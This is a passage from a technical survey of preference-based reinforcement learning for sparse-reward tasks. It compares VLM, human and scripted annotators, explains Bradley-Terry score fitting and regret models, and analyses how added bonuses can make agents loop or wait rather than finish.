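SPEAR gives the agent a rough reward at the start instead of waiting for varied behaviour to become relevant. The VLM receives a description of the task and of what the robot can measure, and writes a reward function in code. The function may use quantities such as the distance between the gripper and the drawer handle, but not information available only in a simulator. It only has to bring the robot close enough for its attempts to differ, so it does not need to detect when the task is finished.

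While the agent trains on this written reward, the VLM also compares attempts, and its answers train the score model. When the return from the written reward has not improved for a set number of episodes, the program switches the agent to the preference score. After that, control alternates between the learned policy and a random one to keep the attempts varied. The random policy takes over less often over time, in proportion to 1/√n after n episodes.

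Wu and colleagues compared this with four other methods on six Meta-World tasks, with five runs of each. The weakest, VLM-RM, rewards the agent when its camera image matches the text of the goal, and it averaged only 14.9% success at the end of training. The table below covers the other three. Text2Reward, an earlier method, trains the agent on a written reward all the way through. *PEBBLE* had a scripted annotator that used the benchmark's own reward, while *RL-VLM-F* and SPEAR used the same VLM. Success over the last tenth of training was:

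| Task | PEBBLE | RL-VLM-F | Text2Reward | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10.0% | 33.9% | 34.8% | 86.4% |
| Close a drawer | 88.1% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Press a button | 41.2% | 17.9% | 53.7% | 67.0% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 91.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% | 95.1% |
| Close a door | 73.0% | 95.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Open a window | 5.3% | 69.2% | 87.7% | 84.9% |
| Average | 51.4% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 88.9% |

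The 88.9% in the paper's abstract is this final average, up from 88.2% halfway through training. The abstract also reports a lead of 23.3 points over the best competing VLM-based method, but the tables give 22.9 points halfway and 23.8 at the end.

SPEAR's lead over *RL-VLM-F* comes mostly from the drawer-opening and button-pressing tasks. Closing a drawer or a door was easy for nearly every method. The ball task shows most clearly why the switch matters, since the written reward alone reached only 8.9% there. On the window task, the written reward happened to suit the goal and did slightly better than SPEAR.

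A further experiment with the simulated annotator tested the two aids to exploration separately and together. Final success was 25% with neither aid, 67% with the written reward alone, 74% with only alternation with a random policy, and 88% with both. Halfway through training, the combination was at 93%, while the written reward and the random policy alone were at 40% and 26% respectively. Given the spread between runs, the results for the single aids are too close to say which is better. A random policy takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying before asking a VLM to write a reward.

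None of these six tasks tests a deceptive start. In the small maze, a VLM given only the agent's distance to the exit would probably write a reward for reducing it. The agent would go to the dead end and stay there, the return would stop improving, and the program would switch to the preference score. Switching would be right, but by then most of the comparisons used for the score would be about the dead end. The agent would depend on the random policy for attempts that went the other way.

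Wu and colleagues also ran the whole method on a real Mobile ALOHA robot, using one arm and a fixed camera. The robot learned to open a drawer in 18,200 steps, to open a window in 16,600 and to push a ball in 12,600. The VLM answered 720, 660 and 500 questions for these tasks. At one second per step, with a five-second pause after every 50 steps, each task took roughly four to six hours of robot time. To prevent damage, the researchers limited the arm's workspace and gave it a small penalty when something blocked its movement.

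The paper gives no success rates for these three tasks and no results for another method on the same robot, so the experiment shows only that the procedure is practical on hardware. A person also had to put the object back after every episode, about 360 times for the drawer. That person could answer two comparisons per episode and replace the VLM.

### What an answer costs

People, scripted rules and VLMs differ in what they cost and in how they fail.

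| Annotator | Cost | Wrong answers | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 or 48 answers per training run, in sessions of 1–1.5 hours (Muslimani and Taylor) | Not reported | Allowed, rate not reported |
| Scripted rule | Almost nothing, but it needs a reward function | None by its own reward function | None, unless someone programs it |
| VLM | About 30 seconds per question (Wu and colleagues) | 8% on average, 39% for nearly identical images | 30–56% of questions during training |

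Comparisons from people take the most effort to collect. In Muslimani and Taylor's study, each participant supervised one run of SDP and one of PEBBLE, giving at most 96 answers in total. At that rate, the 7,500 answers for the hammering task would take about 80 sessions. Human error is also poorly documented. Of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed, fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the authors.

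Scripted rules can answer enough comparisons for large experiments, which is why most of the results above depend on them. But they require a reward function that already ranks failed attempts correctly, and an experimenter who had one could often train the agent on it directly. Scripted answers can also be worse than a VLM's. On the cube-sweeping task in *RL-VLM-F*, the agent did better with VLM answers than with answers from the benchmark's own reward, probably because that reward also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

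VLMs save people's time, but they answer slowly. In the drawer test with a real VLM, each question took about 30 seconds, far longer than a person needs to watch two two-second clips. The questions took 13.6 hours in total with random selection and 9.1 hours with the new selection, which includes the time to train the network that predicts abstentions.

When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong in two tasks, success fell sharply. The VLMs' average error rate was close to that, at 8%, on frames from a demonstration, which are easier to judge than early failures.

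The number of answers to collect depends on the task and on how well the program chooses its questions, so it is hard to set in advance. *RL-VLM-F* allowed up to 20,000 questions for each of its Meta-World tasks but only 500 for folding a cloth, because of a usage limit on the VLM. On the door-locking task, the MRN version of *SENIOR* came close to 100% success with 250 scripted answers, while other methods needed 1,000 or more. Bıyık's information-gain method includes a rule for stopping when further answers are no longer worth collecting.

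## Learning a score from the comparisons

The usual way to turn answers into a preference score is to fit a model that predicts the answers.

### Fitting the score

The model adds up the scores of the steps in each clip. If the totals are S₁ and S₂, it predicts

P(annotator prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper. If the two totals are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds for the higher-scoring one by about 2.7. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

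Suppose two clips have totals of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the annotator prefers the first. The loss measures how badly a prediction turned out:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the annotator's actual answer)

The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator picks the first clip, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the annotator picks the second. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the sum of these losses across all comparisons. An answer that agrees with the prediction widens the gap between the two clips' scores. One that disagrees narrows it, and in this example that adjustment is a little over twice as strong. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each clip.

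As with whole attempts, a single answer doesn't show which part of a clip was good. If the annotator prefers a clip that goes up twice in the maze and then bumps into a wall, the bump gets as much credit as the two good moves. Only other comparisons can correct this, such as one in which a clip full of bumps loses.

The score also ranks pairs that nobody has compared. If clip B scores 0.8 higher than clip A, and clip C scores 0.8 higher than B, then C scores 1.6 higher than A, and the model predicts an 83% chance that the annotator prefers C to A. This assumes that preferences are transitive. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites psychological research against that assumption. The assumption is probably safe when annotators judge only progress towards an exit, but less so when they weigh speed against risk.

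Wrong answers are a bigger problem, because the loss from a single answer has no upper limit. If the model scores one clip 10 points higher and the annotator picks the other by mistake, that answer adds about 10 to the loss, as much as 27 correct answers at 0.37 each. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% and limits the loss from any one answer to 3.0.

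Rajaram and colleagues split the pairs into a preferred group and a rejected group. Their network encodes all the preferred clips together as one list of numbers, and the agent's reward at each step is the similarity between its attempt so far and that list. A single wrong answer matters less this way, but if B beat A and lost to C, B goes into both groups and the ranking of the three is lost. That ranking matters most early in training, when every attempt fails.

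### What comparisons leave undetermined

If the program adds 0.1 to the score of every step, two 50-step clips each gain 5 points. The difference between them stays the same, and so does every prediction. No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can show whether the original or the raised scores are right.

The agent's episodes vary in length, however. With a discount factor of 0.95, an extra 0.1 per step is worth up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2.0, twice the reward for stepping onto the exit. Reaching the exit ends the episode and stops this extra reward, so an offset that reflects no annotator's preference can make waiting worthwhile.

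Comparisons don't determine the scale of the score either. Doubling every score has the same effect on the predictions as assuming a more consistent annotator. If a scripted annotator never makes a mistake and the model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling the scores always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing them until something limits their size. A large score may therefore mean only that the answers were consistent, so the weight of a bonus has to be set some other way.

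Christiano and colleagues dealt with both problems by normalising the scores, rescaling them to an average of zero and a constant spread before the agent trains on them. This sets the scale and offset, but both depend on which steps the program averages over. Suppose half the agent's steps score 0 and half score 1. Normalised to a standard deviation of 1, these scores become −1 and +1. Once the agent has improved and 90% of its steps score 1, they become −3 and +0.33. The reward for a good step has fallen by two thirds, although no annotator has changed an answer. An above-average score also still rewards the agent for staying in a state, by up to 6.7 in total even at +0.33 per step.

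An offset does no harm if every episode has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from all their tasks, explaining that an ending gives away information about the task, for example when an episode stops because the robot has fallen over. Doing the same in the maze would require the agent to stay on the exit square, still collecting the score, until time ran out.

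### What people compare

The model above assumes that annotators judge a clip by the reward collected within it, known as its partial return. This assumption is odd for a sparse task, because annotators still prefer some clips to others even though almost every clip has a partial return of zero.

The problem appears if we change the maze slightly so that each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, and the agent starts 12 steps from the exit. In one clip the agent takes two steps right, towards the dead end, and in the other it takes two steps up. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer each one. But the first clip ends 14 steps from the exit and the second ends 10 steps away, and most people who can see the maze would prefer the second.

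The alternative is to assume that annotators judge how good the decisions were. The regret of a clip is the return it gave away compared with the best possible play:

regret = best return from the clip's first state − (reward within the clip + best return from its last state)

The clip towards the dead end has a regret of −12 − (−2 − 14) = 4. The clip that goes up has a regret of −12 − (−2 − 10) = 0. If the model uses minus the regret instead of the total reward, it predicts a 98% chance that the annotator prefers going up. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a pair of clips that also have regrets of 4 and 0.

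*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced the regret model. The regret model predicted a set of real human preferences better than partial return did, and learning with it required fewer comparisons.

Regret assumes that the annotator knows the best way to continue. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people often don't, and that they can more easily guess what the agent they are watching will do next. Their model adds the expected future return of the agent's own policy to the reward within the clip. The two assumptions lead to different judgments of an agent that climbs to the top left corner of the maze and always turns back there. An annotator thinking of the best route will approve of the climb, while one who expects the agent to turn back will see little value in it.

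Most researchers still use the partial return model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes this to the model's simplicity and the amount of research already built on it. Learning a reward under the regret model is harder because the program has to keep estimating the best possible behavior as the reward changes throughout training.

### When the score is really an advantage

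Knox and colleagues argue that fitting a partial-return model may learn something other than a reward. Fitting assigns each step a number so that the totals predict the annotators' answers. If annotators judge by regret, each number is the step's negated regret rather than its reward.

This quantity is the optimal advantage, which is the return from an action minus the return from the best action in the same state, assuming every later action is optimal. Researchers also use "advantage" for a comparison with the policy's average action, but here the comparison is with the best action, so the advantage is never above zero. If each step in the maze reduces the return by 1, going up from the start has an optimal advantage of 0. Bumping into a wall there has an advantage of −1 because it wastes a step, and going right has an advantage of −2 because the agent has to come back.

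Using an exact optimal advantage as the reward is harmless. The best possible return from every state is then 0, and an agent gets it only by never making a mistake, so the optimal policies stay the same whatever the discount factor. Learning also becomes easier because the agent finds out about a mistake immediately. Ng and colleagues had already described this reward as the result of an especially good choice of potential, the best return available from each state. Adding the exact advantage to the task reward as a bonus is also safe, provided the annotator had the same task reward in mind, because the bonus lowers the return of every policy except the optimal one.

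The undetermined offset spoils this. If the fitted score is 1.5 too high everywhere, a step up from the start earns 1.5 and the step back down earns −0.5. Each round trip then earns 1.0, so without discounting the agent does best by walking up and down forever. With an offset of 0.5, the round trip earns −1.0 and the agent still heads for the exit. In this maze, the best behavior switches at an offset of 1. An offset that is too low encourages the agent to end the episode. This is harmless if the exit is the only way to end it, but a robot that can end its episode by falling over may learn to fall.

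Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with 1,080 learned scores. For each score, they compared an agent that trained on it as a reward with one that picked the highest-scoring action in every state. An offset cannot affect the second agent, because it raises every action's score equally. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted which agent would do better by checking whether any loop had a positive total. A positive loop kept the reward-trained agent from ending the episode, while negative loops drove it to end the episode.

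Knox and colleagues also tried a remedy that works with episodes of different lengths. They let clips run past the end of an episode, where every step has a true reward of 0. A three-step clip that reaches the exit on its first step then contains one ordinary step, while a clip from elsewhere contains three, so adding a constant to the scores of ordinary steps alone changes the prediction. In 30 random grid worlds, the remedy brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

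In another test on 100 tasks, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted score than from the true reward. However, a program generated all the comparisons in these experiments from the regret model, and the learning-speed test used 100,000 error-free comparisons. The results therefore describe what happens if people judge by regret and answer far more questions than anyone would.

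Comparisons of single images, as in *RL-VLM-F*, need a different interpretation again. An image shows no action, so the annotator has no decision to judge. An annotator who picks the image closer to success is judging how promising the state is, so the score should resemble the best return available from that state. Such a score is a natural candidate for a potential, but using it as the reward at every step rewards the agent for staying in promising states.

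### How well learned scores train agents

Christiano and colleagues gave the first strong evidence that an agent can learn complex behaviour from a score fitted to comparisons. In 2017 they trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using only the learned score. Annotators compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On most tasks, human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as scripted ones, though each human result came from a single run.

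Agents trained on a score learned from 1,400 scripted answers did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned score was higher for behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the agent had less to work out. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than scripted ones, apparently because people had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

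The racing game Enduro is the closest of their tasks to a sparse-reward problem. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an agent exploring at random rarely does. Scripted answers based on the game's points didn't help much, since they contained the same sparse information. People, however, preferred any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, and the agent that learned from them beat A3C, a standard algorithm that trained on the true points. The human comparisons thus made up for weak exploration, though a different algorithm, DQN, did about as well as the human-trained agent using the points alone.

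The score was reliable only for the kind of behaviour annotators had seen. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

The standard method has done less well in more recent results. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained drones to perform stunts. An agent using a standard learned score reached 55.2% of the performance of one trained on a hand-written reward, while an agent using their method reached 88.4%. On a simulated walking task with 1,000 scripted comparisons, the standard method scored 719 and theirs scored 815, compared with 931 for the true reward.

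Their method replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with one that accounts for uncertainty in the score. It again measures this uncertainty by how much several copies of the score model disagree. If the two clips have totals of 1.2 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the new formula predicts an 87% chance that the annotator prefers the first clip. With a standard deviation of 3 on each, it predicts 57%. The method also gives the agent extra reward where the copies disagree, so part of the improvement comes from better exploration rather than a more accurate score.

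Merk and colleagues also found that hand-written rewards agreed with people's judgement of the stunts only 60.7% of the time. So matching the hand-written reward is a weak test of a learned score for tasks where style matters, though not for a maze with a single exit.

### Combining comparisons with progress labels

All these scores must be learned from scratch for each new task. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead trained one general model that can score videos of tasks it has not seen before. They fine-tuned a VLM with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recorded attempts, including many failures, by 21 kinds of robot and by people.

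The model learns from two main signals. One is a progress label for each frame. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets a progress of t/T, so the labels rise steadily from near 0 to 1. This is easy to calculate for a success but not for a failure, where the robot may advance, drop the object and start again. Failed attempts therefore enter mainly through the other signal, which is a comparison of two whole attempts. No person had to answer these comparisons, because the program built them in three ways:

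- It paired two attempts at the same task and preferred the one with the better recorded outcome.
- It paired attempts at different tasks and preferred the one that matched the instruction.
- It ran part of a successful video backwards and preferred the original.

In Robometer, a separate output of the network predicts the preference, whereas the Bradley-Terry model calculates it from the step scores. The comparisons therefore influence Robometer's progress score only through the part of the network that both outputs share. The progress labels fix the score's range, from 0 for no progress to 1 for a finished task, so it has no arbitrary offset. Using the score as a reward at every step is still unsafe, because a robot that stops at 0.9 would keep collecting 0.9 each time.

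Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 attempts recorded at three institutions, none of which appeared in the training data. The table shows the effect of adding each kind of training. Frame order measures how steadily the score rises during a successful attempt, and is 1 if the score rises throughout. Ranking is the share of pairs of attempts that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The gap is the difference between the average final scores of successes and failures.

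| Training | Frame order | Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The comparisons hardly change the frame-order score, because a model can do well on it by giving later frames higher scores whether or not the robot is succeeding. Their benefit appears in the ranking score, which was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the best rival model. If there were no ties, about 82% of pairs were in the right order, compared with about 75% for the rival.

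On a real robot arm, training started from π₀, the pretrained model that Tsao and colleagues also used. With Robometer's rewards, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% on one task within 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With the rival model's rewards, it ended at 55% on the first task and 20% on the second. The rival model often assigned the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from 20 trials, too few to make small differences meaningful, but the differences here are large.

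Liang and colleagues compared a version of Robometer with sparse reward in simulation, on two tasks that the agent could eventually learn from sparse reward alone. Training with Robometer was two to four times as efficient. They chose these tasks because both kinds of training would succeed, which makes the comparison of speed fair. The results provide no evidence about tasks that the agent would never solve with sparse reward alone.

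Progress labels based on time suit mazes because they follow the corridors and avoid the error of straight-line distance. In a demonstration of the 12-step route, the top left corner comes after 3 steps and gets a progress of 0.25, although it is further from the exit in a straight line than the start is. But the labels require a successful demonstration, and Robometer's training data is mostly about handling objects, so its scores for mazes remain untested. Robometer also relies on video alone, so it cannot detect by touch whether a grip is secure. The same weakness allowed a well-known simulated hand to appear to grasp its object without doing so.

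### Learning without a score

Some methods update the policy directly from the comparisons, without learning a score. In SP3O, the agent makes a batch of attempts, and the program cuts them into short clips and pairs them. The annotator compares each pair many times, and the program converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in return. If the annotator picks the first clip 35 times out of 50, the difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The program then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, in proportion to that difference, and repeats the process with the new policy.

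Assmus and colleagues prove that comparing short clips can change the policy in the same direction as comparing whole attempts, if annotators also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. The best length is a compromise, because very short clips depend heavily on the annotator's guess about the future and long ones leave fewer pairs for the same viewing time. On three simulated robots, when episodes were longest, SP3O beat three other methods that don't use a score for at least one of the clip lengths tried. These robot experiments did not include a method that learns a score.

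This method requires many answers. In these experiments, a simulated annotator gave 50 answers per pair, for at least 45 pairs in each of 100 updates, or at least 225,000 answers per run. The annotator also has to keep answering for as long as training continues, because only the policy stores what the annotator has taught.

The main drawback for someone who wants a bonus is that, without a score, there is no number to add to the task reward and no potential to calculate for a new state. It is also impossible to look up which squares of the maze the annotator's answers favour and notice that the dead end is among them. The agent could still learn from the task reward in separate updates, as in Wang and colleagues' method, which alternates between the task reward and preferred attempts. Assmus and colleagues suggest using a learned model of the annotator's preferences to reduce the number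 of questions, but they note that it could have some of the same problems as a reward model.

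## Adding the score directly to the task reward

The simplest way to use a preference score H is to multiply it by a weight w and add it to the task reward R at every step:

training reward = R + w × H

This helps because a learning algorithm can improve a policy only if some attempts earn more than others. In the small maze, almost every early attempt has a task return of 0. Suppose w is 0.02 and H is the share of the correct route that the agent has covered, which is 0 at the start and 0.25 at the top left corner. An agent that stays at the start still gets nothing. One that goes up three squares and right one gets scores of 1/12, 2/12, 3/12 and 4/12, for a total bonus of about 0.017 before discounting. This bonus separates the two attempts, and the agent starts receiving it with its first correct step. A full trip to the exit earns 1 from the task and only 0.13 in bonuses.

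The same sum also gives the agent a way to earn reward without finishing.

### When waiting is worth more than the exit

Suppose the annotator judges by straight-line distance, so the dead end has a high score. To keep the calculation simple, let the agent get a bonus b for every step that ends in the dead end and no bonus anywhere else. It can stay there by walking into a wall. It arrives on its fourth step, and from then on it collects

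b × (γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + …) = b × γ³ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.95, this is about 17.1 × b. Going straight to the exit is worth about 0.57. Waiting is therefore the better policy whenever b is above 0.57 / 17.1, or about 0.033. A bonus this small can outweigh the exit's reward of 1 because the agent can collect it repeatedly.

With γ at 0.99, waiting is worth about 97 × b and the exit about 0.90, so the limit on b falls to 0.0092, less than a third of what it was. Designers tend to choose a high γ for long tasks, because a lower one would make the distant reward nearly worthless, so the bonus has to be smallest in the tasks with the sparsest rewards.

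The limit also depends on where the agent is and where it can collect the bonus:

| Where the agent gets b at every step | Where it begins | Waiting wins at γ = 0.95 if b exceeds | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Start | 0.033 | 0.0092 |
| Dead end | Dead end | 0.023 | 0.0086 |
| Last square before the exit | Start | 0.050 | 0.010 |

When γ is 0.95 and b is between 0.023 and 0.033, going to the exit is still optimal from the start, but an agent that has wandered into the dead end does best to stay there. Testing only the optimal route from the start would miss this problem, which a learning agent could easily run into.

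Better annotators don't remove the danger either, because the last square before the exit deserves a high score. If b exceeds 1 − γ there, the agent gets a higher return by staying on that square than by stepping onto the exit.

These limits assume that episodes can go on forever. If they end after 100 steps, the limit for the dead end at γ = 0.99 rises from 0.0092 to about 0.015. The limits apply to the product w × H. Comparisons don't determine the scale or zero point of H, so a weight that was safe for one score model may be unsafe for another.

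Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found a similar failure in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote the bonuses as code, and one version gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, collecting that bonus forever is worth up to 2.0, while finishing is worth at most 1.

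### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of this kind comes from a much older paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal.

The agent in Randløv (1998), *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), needed no bonus at the balancing stage. It observed how far the bicycle was tilting, how the tilt was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It could turn the handlebars or lean, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Across 40 agents, an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. An untrained agent falls in every attempt, so it always gets feedback to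 learn from, even though the penalty is rare within an attempt.

An untrained agent never reaches a distant goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it. At first they did not penalize riding away from the goal, and the agent rode in circles near its starting point. It headed towards the goal for about half of each lap, collecting the reward, and received no penalty for the other half.

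The bicycle's bonus came from a handwritten rule, but an annotator who approves of every clip in which the bicycle heads for the goal would produce much the same score. Adding that score at every step would also reward riding in circles. A matching penalty for riding away from the goal makes the total bonus for a full lap roughly zero. Ng and colleagues developed this idea into potential-based shaping.

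### Choosing the weight and fading it

One way to prevent such behaviour is to keep the weight small. If every score lies between 0 and some maximum, an agent that never finishes can collect at most w × maximum / (1 − γ). An agent n steps from the exit can get at least γⁿ⁻¹ by going there. Finishing is therefore always better than never finishing if

w × maximum score < γⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − γ)

where n is the distance from the farthest state. In the small maze, that state is the dead end, 16 steps away, which gives 0.023 again. In a maze where the farthest state is 200 steps away, with γ at 0.99, the limit is only 0.0014. A bonus that small may have little effect on learning. The rule also allows detours, since it ensures only that the agent finishes eventually.

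In practice, researchers usually try several weights. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes such a test, although with a curiosity bonus instead of a preference score. The table shows the share of successes in the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, on two sizes of the key-and-door task:

| Grid | No bonus | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
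| 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

On the small grid, the agent didn't need a bonus, and a weight of just 0.1 ruined its performance. On the larger grid it did need help, but this bonus wasn't useful at any weight. Tuning the weight can limit the damage from a bonus, but it can't add information that the bonus lacks. With a handwritten reward and tuned bonuses, the agent solved the larger grid in every run. In a separate four-room navigation task, though, handwritten bonuses lowered success from 27.2% to 17.7%. So even a careful designer should compare each weight with a weight of zero, using task success as the measure, because a higher weight raises the training reward even if the agent does no better at the task.

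Another control is to start with a large weight and reduce it. Suppose the dead end has a score of 1, and the weight starts at 0.1 and halves every 1,000 episodes. With γ at 0.95, the exit becomes the best choice from the starting position after about 1,600 episodes, and from the dead end as well after about 2,100. After that, the training reward no longer favours waiting.

Fading the bonus corrects the objective without undoing what the agent has learned, so the agent may still wait in the dead end. By then it has practised waiting there for about 2,000 episodes, and if it has never reached the exit, it has no experience that would lead it to leave. The remaining bonus also still favours staying over any small change. If the score does guide the agent towards the exit, the bonus may disappear before the agent has found it. A designer could avoid that by fading the weight as the success rate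 rises instead of on a fixed schedule, but if the agent is stuck in the dead end, its success rate won't rise and the bonus will never fade.

The program has to recalculate the bonus on stored experience whenever the score or its weight changes. PIES, a method designed for policy invariance, keeps the advice out of the reward and uses it only to influence the choice of actions, with a weight that fades over time.

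### Giving the bonus less often

The dead end is dangerous because the agent can collect the bonus there at every step. If it gets the bonus only on its first visit in an episode, waiting earns nothing more. The worst it can do is fetch the bonus and walk back to the exit, which takes 20 steps. With γ at 0.95, this detour beats the direct route only if the bonus is above 0.22, nearly seven times the limit for a bonus at every step. With γ at 0.99, where later rewards are discounted less, the limit is 0.071. Even above these limits, the agent reaches the exit.

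One-time bonuses suit tasks with clear milestones, such as picking up a key. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that these bonuses prevent accumulation but can still change which route the agent prefers. With a preference score, the program could give a bonus the first time the score passes a threshold. The agent also needs to know which bonuses it has already received. Otherwise the same square gives a reward on one visit and nothing on the next, for no reason the agent can observe.

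A different restriction is to give the bonus only where the score model is confident. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) does this in the Atari games Bowling and Skiing, where rewards are sparse or come very late. A person watches recordings of the agent's play and marks actions and situations as good or bad, but can also answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest of a recording. Several copies of a network, each trained on a different sample of the answers, then predict the best action in each situation. The agent gets a bonus of 1 only if it takes that action and the copies agree closely enough. The labels on situations produce a second bonus in a similar way.

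With this help, the agent scored about 180 in Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched an expert in Skiing. These scores are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the confidence check contributed.

The check guards against wrong scores in situations unlike any the person has labelled, but not against mistakes the person makes consistently. If the person always marks the move into the dead end as good, all the copies learn this, their scores agree, and the agent gets the full bonus.

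Xiao and colleagues also measure agreement in an odd way, by subtracting the standard deviation of the actions' ID numbers from 1. If four of five copies choose action 1 and the fifth chooses action 2, the confidence is 0.55. If the fifth chooses action 6, it is −1.24, although one copy in five disagrees in both cases. The order in which the programmer listed the actions therefore affects how bonuses are assigned. Using the share of copies that agree would avoid this.

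### Rewarding disagreement

RUNE, a preference-based method from 2022, rewards the agent for the very thing that FRESH filters out. It trains several copies of the score model and gives the agent

average score + β × standard deviation of the copies' scores

where the weight β shrinks during training. The second term is a bonus for going where the copies disagree. Suppose three copies all score one square 0.8, and score another square 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The first square has the higher average, but its disagreement bonus is zero. The second gets 0.33 × β, although the annotator may turn out to dislike it.

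A preference bonus rewards the agent for doing what the annotator seems to like, whereas the disagreement bonus rewards it for producing attempts that would be informative to compare. Once annotators have compared enough clips from the dead end, the copies should agree about it, and the disagreement bonus fades whether the agreed score is high or low. A preference bonus for the same square continues as long as the score stays high.

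This works only if annotators keep answering questions about the new attempts. If they stop, the copies' predictions for the same squares may still differ, and only the shrinking β limits how long the agent is rewarded for visiting them.

RUNE adds its disagreement bonus to the learned score rather than to a task reward, so the agent's main objective is still the learned score, including its errors. Someone with a sparse task reward could add only the disagreement bonus to it, which would test whether preferences can guide exploration.

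### Learning only a correction

If a rough reward already exists, annotators don't have to teach the whole score. *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, splits the reward into two parts:

training reward = known reward + learned correction

The known part of the reward can be a designer's best guess. The program adds a correction to it when predicting the annotators' answers, and training changes only the correction.

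Suppose the known reward in the maze depends on straight-line distance to the goal. A clip that enters the dead end totals 0.8, and a clip that goes up the correct corridor totals 0.3. Before any correction, the model predicts a 62% chance that the annotator prefers the dead-end clip. If the annotator judges progress along the corridors and keeps choosing the corridor clip, training lowers the correction for the dead end and raises it for the corridor. For the model to predict that choice with 90% confidence, the corridor clip must total 2.2 points more than the dead-end clip. It starts 0.5 points behind, so the correction must change the difference by 2.7 points.

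Learning a correction to a known reward should take fewer answers than learning a reward from scratch if the known reward is right in most places. But it saves almost no answers when the known reward is a sparse task reward. Nearly every early clip then has a known reward of 0, so the correction has to account for all the answers, and the result is an ordinary preference score added to the task reward. Like any other added score, the correction can also let the agent get more reward by waiting than by finishing the task. The method suits a designer who wants the comparisons to change a faulty objective, because it doesn't guarantee that the original optimal policy stays optimal.

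### Praise and action labels

Like FRESH, the main studies that combine human signals with a sparse task reward use praise, ratings or labels for single actions, not comparisons. This matters for the weighted sum because praise has a natural zero point. Positive numbers mean approval and negative numbers mean disapproval, whereas a score fitted to comparisons shows only that one clip is better than another. The studies are good evidence that frequent human signals can help where the task reward is sparse, but weaker evidence that a preference score would be as easy to add.

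Knox and Stone began this line of work by combining TAMER, their praise-and-blame method, with reinforcement learning. In their 2010 study, a model H first learned to predict the trainer's feedback, and the agent then learned from the task reward and H. They tested eight ways of using H. One added its weighted output to the reward, and others used it to influence the choice of actions. The best combinations did better than either signal alone. In their 2012 paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, the trainer gives feedback while the agent is already learning from the task.

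In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested simple addition with far more people. Fifty participants with no training in the method each watched an agent learn for ten minutes and rated it continuously by moving a mouse over a scale from −1 to +1. The program added each rating to the task reward, allowing one or two seconds for reaction time. A model of the participant's ratings then supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

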